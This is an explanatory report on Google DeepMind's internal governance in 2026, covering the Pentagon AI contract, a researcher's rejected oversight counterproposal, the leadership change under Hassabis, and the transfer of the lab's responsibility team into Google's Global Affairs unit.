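Walker's organisation published the shared idea before Hassabis did, and there is no sign that it endorsed his stronger terms. It is harder to establish who thought of the idea first. Axios reported that Hassabis had spent months briefing the Trump administration, other lab leaders and European officials, so he was probably promoting his plan before the white paper came out. Two parts of one company are unlikely to have arrived separately at the same analogy in the same summer. More likely, they had discussed the general design, and Hassabis then went further than the company had in an essay under his own name. Axios called the essay a "personal manifesto", which fits this explanation, although Hassabis signed it with his Google DeepMind title.

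### The Pentagon contract

In April 2026 Google signed a contract letting the Pentagon use its AI. Google had to accept or refuse particular terms, whereas a white paper can leave disagreements open. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had pressed AI companies to allow "all lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused, and the government declared it a supply-chain risk.

Much of what is public about the argument inside Google over the Pentagon deal comes from Alex Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. Turner, who opposed the deal and was then a research scientist at the lab, wrote a 25-page counterproposal with contract language and an oversight system. It required human control over each use of force and barred using Google's AI to turn bulk data into profiles of people who were not already under investigation. Seven senior employees would advise on military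 contracts, and the company's AI staff would learn from a yearly report if management overrode their advice.

Turner sent the document to Hassabis on 1 April. Hassabis told him to have two senior people evaluate it. Turner describes them as working in policy at Google DeepMind, so they appear to have belonged to the lab and not to Global Affairs. He has not named them, and they could have worked for Larter or elsewhere in Lue's organisation.

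One senior staff member referred Turner to more junior colleagues, who discussed the proposal with him but told him not to expect an answer for months. One of the senior staff also asked for updates as events developed. But according to Turner, they never gave him a judgment on the proposal, and Google signed the contract a few weeks after he had sent the proposal. He left the company on 9 June. This account comes only from Turner, who resigned in protest, and outsiders cannot check the private exchanges he describes. He would have known which part of the company the policy staff worked for, though, and had little reason to misstate it.

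The episode suggests that Hassabis regarded the lab's policy staff as the right people to assess a proposal on military use, but it does not show that they had any authority over the contract. When Turner had earlier objected to Google's work for US immigration agencies, Jeff Dean suggested that he write to Sundar Pichai, Hassabis and Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud. All three ran businesses, and none replied. Dean did not suggest Walker, although Walker's lawyers would normally review a contract of this kind.

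Turner also asked Google's legal department, which is part of Walker's organisation, to have the company file a brief in support of Anthropic's lawsuit against the government. Google did not file one. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, signed a brief as an individual, as did other Google employees. His public position therefore went further than the company's.

In February 2025 Hassabis co-wrote a post announcing new AI Principles, which no longer contained the 2018 commitments not to pursue certain weapons and surveillance uses. Those commitments might have settled the matter of the Pentagon contract. Without an explicit ban to apply, a council that checked the contract against the principles would have had to weigh its benefits and harms. Reviewers could still say no to military work. In February 2026 Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone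 swarms after an internal ethics review, according to records that Bloomberg saw, though it officially cited a lack of resources. Which body carried out that review is not public.

In a brief explanation, Google management told staff that offering access to its commercial models on industry-standard terms was a responsible way to support national security. According to press reports, the parties agreed in the contract that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The contract reportedly gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions. Turner considers the restrictions unenforceable.

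Several employees have said publicly that they resigned over the deal, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle*. Hassabis had defended military work in general in an interview after the 2025 revision. He argued that "nothing's changed about our principles", because the company had always required a project's benefits to substantially outweigh its harms, and said that the world had become more dangerous and Google needed to work with governments. Neither he nor Google appears to have explained publicly what happened to Turner's counterproposal.

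## What did Google move from DeepMind to Global Affairs in 2026?

In August 2026 Google told DeepMind's responsibility team, about 90 people, that it would move to Global Affairs in early September. Google probably moved the lab's policy staff into its central organisation as well, but the evidence for that is much weaker, consisting of a second-hand report and a Reuters story that does not name the teams. The news of both moves came after Demis Hassabis gave up running the lab on 5 August.

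### The change at the top of the lab

Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and continued to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the lab's chief technology officer, took over as senior vice-president, reporting to Sundar Pichai. Nobody replaced Hassabis as chief executive. In the notes to staff that Google published that day, Pichai put Kavukcuoglu in charge of Gemini development, frontier research, and the teams for the Gemini app and outside developers. Neither these notes nor the merger notes of April 2023 mentioned policy staff.

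Hassabis's new duties are closer to policy than Kavukcuoglu's. Pichai wrote that Hassabis had been "spending a lot of his time engaging externally" and would now focus on shaping the future of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Hassabis expected to work with Pichai on "strategic and global AGI matters" and to advise the lab's leaders from London. So he would probably remain the person ministers asked to meet, especially in Britain, where he had signed the lab's agreement with the government eight months earlier.

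Hassabis lost the authority to commit the lab. Cai reports in *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* that a Google spokesperson told Reuters Kavukcuoglu would have the final say on the lab's major decisions. A government that wanted early access to a model or a later release date could still ask Hassabis, but would need Kavukcuoglu to agree. Kavukcuoglu had moved from London to California in 2025. Even before that, one of Cai's sources said, he was the lab's main contact for Google Cloud, which sells AI to governments among other customers. He therefore knew the company's commercial side well, but neither note gave him a role in dealing with regulators.

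The daily work may have changed less than the job titles. *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Semafor report that Hassabis had been withdrawing from day-to-day management for a year. Five of Cai's sources said that Kavukcuoglu had been overseeing model development for more than a year. Hassabis was already doing much of what a chair does, but as chief executive he could have objected, with some weight, to a plan to take teams out of his lab.

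Some staff saw the change as part of a longer trend. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), one engineer said Google had been slowly moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for a while. Several staff feared that the "firewall" between the lab and its parent was breaking down, according to *Google’s DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (Nolan, 2026). A Google spokesperson disputed this and said the lab would keep separate leadership and its research autonomy. That assurance does not cover policy, legal or human-resources staff, and the engineers were not describing those departments either.

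### The transfer of the responsibility team

Erin Woo of The Wall Street Journal broke the story of the transfer in late August. She had reviewed the internal email announcing it, according to Drecksler (2026), in *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team into the unit that runs*. The Journal also saw discussions on an internal message board, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. An internal email is better evidence than a job title or a biography, and the reports show that Google had decided on the transfer and told its staff. But Drecksler, Blueprint for Free Speech and DIGITIMES, which placed the move within a wider reorganisation in early September, all wrote before it took effect, so their reports cannot confirm that it went ahead on time.

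The team tested whether Google's models posed chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, for example by helping someone make a weapon. It also studied how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects on users.

Members of the team objected to the move because they thought their research would be less independent in an organisation that also handles lobbying, and that they would see less of what the Gemini developers were doing. Seeing less could limit their testing. If the developers are training a model to plan laboratory experiments, for example, a tester who hears about it early can design a test for that ability, perhaps with outside biologists. If the tester first sees the model shortly before release, there may only be time to repeat the tests used on the previous version. Blueprint for Free Speech describes the same worry in broader terms, saying that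 with less access the team might not know which research questions to ask.

Some of the staff asked to join research teams that were staying in the lab, and Google refused. None of the accounts includes Google's reason. The company may have wanted to keep the team intact, because specialists in biological or nuclear risk are hard to replace and the team would have struggled to do its job if it had lost several of them when it moved. After the refusals, staff who believed the work belonged beside the developers had to either move with it or look for another job.

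Google replied that many of its teams work on safety and responsibility. It told the Journal that bringing the responsibility teams closer together was "strengthening their ability to inform safety for our models and products". The reply addresses coordination but not the complaint about access to the Gemini developers.

*Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns*, an unsigned online summary, reports that the team would keep its access to the lab's computing resources, while safety teams working on model behaviour, privacy and security would stay in the lab. The source is weak, but the staff's refused requests to move to research teams fit the claim that some teams stayed. If the team did keep its computing access, the testers could still run large experiments on a finished model, but they would depend on colleagues in another organisation to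 tell them what was coming next.

The transfer may also affect who co-chairs the lab's Responsibility and Safety Council. Google DeepMind listed Helen King as a co-chair, and she probably led the transferred team, judging by her title of vice-president for responsibility. If she moved with the team and kept her seat, a member of Kent Walker's organisation would co-chair the group that reviews the lab's research. If she gave up the seat, the lab would need a replacement with comparable knowledge of the tests.

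### Did the policy staff move too?

According to a news aggregator, Quartz reported that Google was also moving the lab's policy and human-resources functions into its central organisation. The report is unconfirmed, and it is the only one that mentions policy staff.

The best evidence of a move comes from Cai. On 6 August, the day after the leadership change, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu held a meeting for the whole lab. Two of Cai's sources said they told staff that several nontechnical teams were leaving the lab for the corporate reporting structure. Cai does not name the teams, and Google declined to answer questions about changes to the lab's structure.

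Policy and human resources fit that description. The responsibility team fits it badly, because testing a model for biological or nuclear risks is technical work. So the leaders were probably talking at least partly about other teams. A research lab has only a few nontechnical departments of any size, and besides policy and human resources, the obvious candidates are legal, communications and finance. Cai's account alone would support little more than a guess, but together with the Quartz report, it makes it more likely than not that at least some policy staff moved.

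Even if DeepMind's policy staff did move, it is not known which of them went or whom they now report to. A move to Google's "central organisation" could send different departments to different places. Human-resources (HR) staff would presumably join Google's own HR department. Policy staff would most naturally join Global Affairs, because it already contains Karan Bhatia's government affairs team.

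Google could have fitted the DeepMind staff into Global Affairs in at least two ways, though there is no public evidence for either. Owen Larter's frontier policy team could have joined Bhatia's organisation as a specialist group, much like the issue-based centres Bhatia set up in 2019. Or Tom Lue could have moved with the whole of Frontier AI Global Affairs and begun reporting to Walker. The second would have been less disruptive because it would have kept the lawyers, policy staff and safety governance specialists together, but it would also have ended the reporting line that seems to have run from Lue to Ibrahim.

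Job titles do not settle what moved. The latest dated evidence of Larter's and Ibrahim's titles predates the early September reorganisation. A later title might not help, because staff who move can keep "DeepMind" in their titles, and Google was already advertising the lab's policy jobs under the Google name in May. A biography or job advertisement that named the manager would be much better evidence.

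Google posted the May advertisement, for someone to prepare the lab's executives to meet governments, less than ten weeks before the meeting of 6 August. It posted another, for a standards manager, in July. Either Google had not yet decided to move the policy staff, or it expected the same people to keep serving the lab's leaders from a different part of the company. Many large companies organize their lawyers and personnel staff in the second way, with specialists who work alongside one business unit but report to a central department. If Google did the same with policy, outsiders might notice very little at first.

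### Earlier moves of responsibility teams

Google had moved similar teams several times before. WIRED described those moves in *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, a 2024 story about the Responsible Innovation team, Google's AI ethics reviewers.

| Date | Team | Destination | Google's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Responsible Innovation | Compliance unit in Global Affairs | More centralised governance across products |
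| January 2024 | About 90% of Responsible Innovation | Trust and Safety, also in Global Affairs | More investment there in AI testing |
| April 2024 | Google Research's responsible AI teams | Google DeepMind | To be closer to where models are built |
| September 2026 (planned) | The lab's responsibility team | Global Affairs | To bring responsibility teams closer together |

According to WIRED, the compliance office that took in the Responsible Innovation team in 2022 was already part of Global Affairs, a point Walker's biography from that year left open. Walker's organisation had therefore been running AI ethics reviews since before the merger. The Responsible Innovation team had stopped the release of image generators and voice synthesis systems that people could have used to make deepfakes. But most product teams could choose whether to consult it, whereas every project had to go through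 a privacy review.

Some members of the review team feared in 2022 that moving into compliance would skew their work, and DeepMind staff had a similar fear in 2026. Google broke up the review team within about two years of the 2022 move. Reviews of the most advanced models passed to DeepMind's own council, and most of the reviewers went to Trust and Safety.

These reviewers were almost certainly among the "other responsibility teams" that Google mentioned in its April 2024 announcement. Pichai argued there that the moves to Trust and Safety and to the lab together made responsibility and accountability clearer. The arrangement made sense because it would put researchers who studied the models with the people building them, and staff who tested products with those who dealt with their abuse.

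The 2026 transfer undoes part of that arrangement. Google has not explained why it changed its mind about the value of being close to the models. It may have moved some of the 90 people from Google Research to the lab in 2024 so they would be near the developers. If so, it moved them out two and a half years later.

### Central teams or teams beside the developers?

Google justifies a central team by the need for coordination. The company puts Gemini into Search, the Gemini app, Google Cloud and many other products, and Trust and Safety already tests AI. Two groups of testers in different organisations may duplicate each other's work or apply different standards. A central team can also apply what it learns from one product to the others. This argument is strongest for the studies of chatbots' psychological effects, because the people who handle complaints and abuse across Google's products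 may notice a problem among users before researchers in a lab do.

A better argument is that people who test a model should not answer to the person who has to release it, though Google did not say this in the statement that the press quoted. Kavukcuoglu was under heavy pressure to release models. By mid-August Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release dates, according to Nolan, and Cai reports that Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, had been urging the lab to move faster since at least April. A tester inside the lab who found a serious problem would have further delayed a model that their own senior managers badly wanted to ship. Walker's organisation has no such deadline. It also has to deal with the lawsuits and investigations if a model causes harm, which gives it a reason to take bad results seriously.

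Global Affairs has a different conflict of interest. Its government affairs staff argue for light regulation, and a finding that a Google model could help someone build a weapon would be useful to legislators who want stricter rules. Its lawyers might prefer testers to put less in writing, in case a court later asks for the documents. Even if no one hides a result, these pressures could affect which questions the team studies and how much of its work it publishes. Publication matters particularly for research on users' mental health, where outside scientists would want to see the data.

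The outside audits in Walker's FARO plan raise the same issue. After the transfer, the organisation that negotiates the terms of those audits would also employ people whose test results the auditors would need.

Moving the team replaces one conflict of interest with another, and it is hard to tell from outside which is worse. It is easier to see that reviewers have better access to information inside the lab. Jen Gennai, who led the Responsible Innovation team, argued in 2022 that early reviews pay for themselves by preventing costly ethical breaches. For an early review to happen, someone has to tell the reviewers what is being built. They find out naturally if they share managers and meetings with the developers. Otherwise, the company needs rules to make sure they are told.

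Google could write rules that guarantee the team access to models during training, notice of new capabilities, and consideration of its findings in the lab's launch reviews. With those guarantees, a central team might be more independent than the old one and nearly as well informed. The lab's current safety framework, which predates the transfer, does not include these guarantees.
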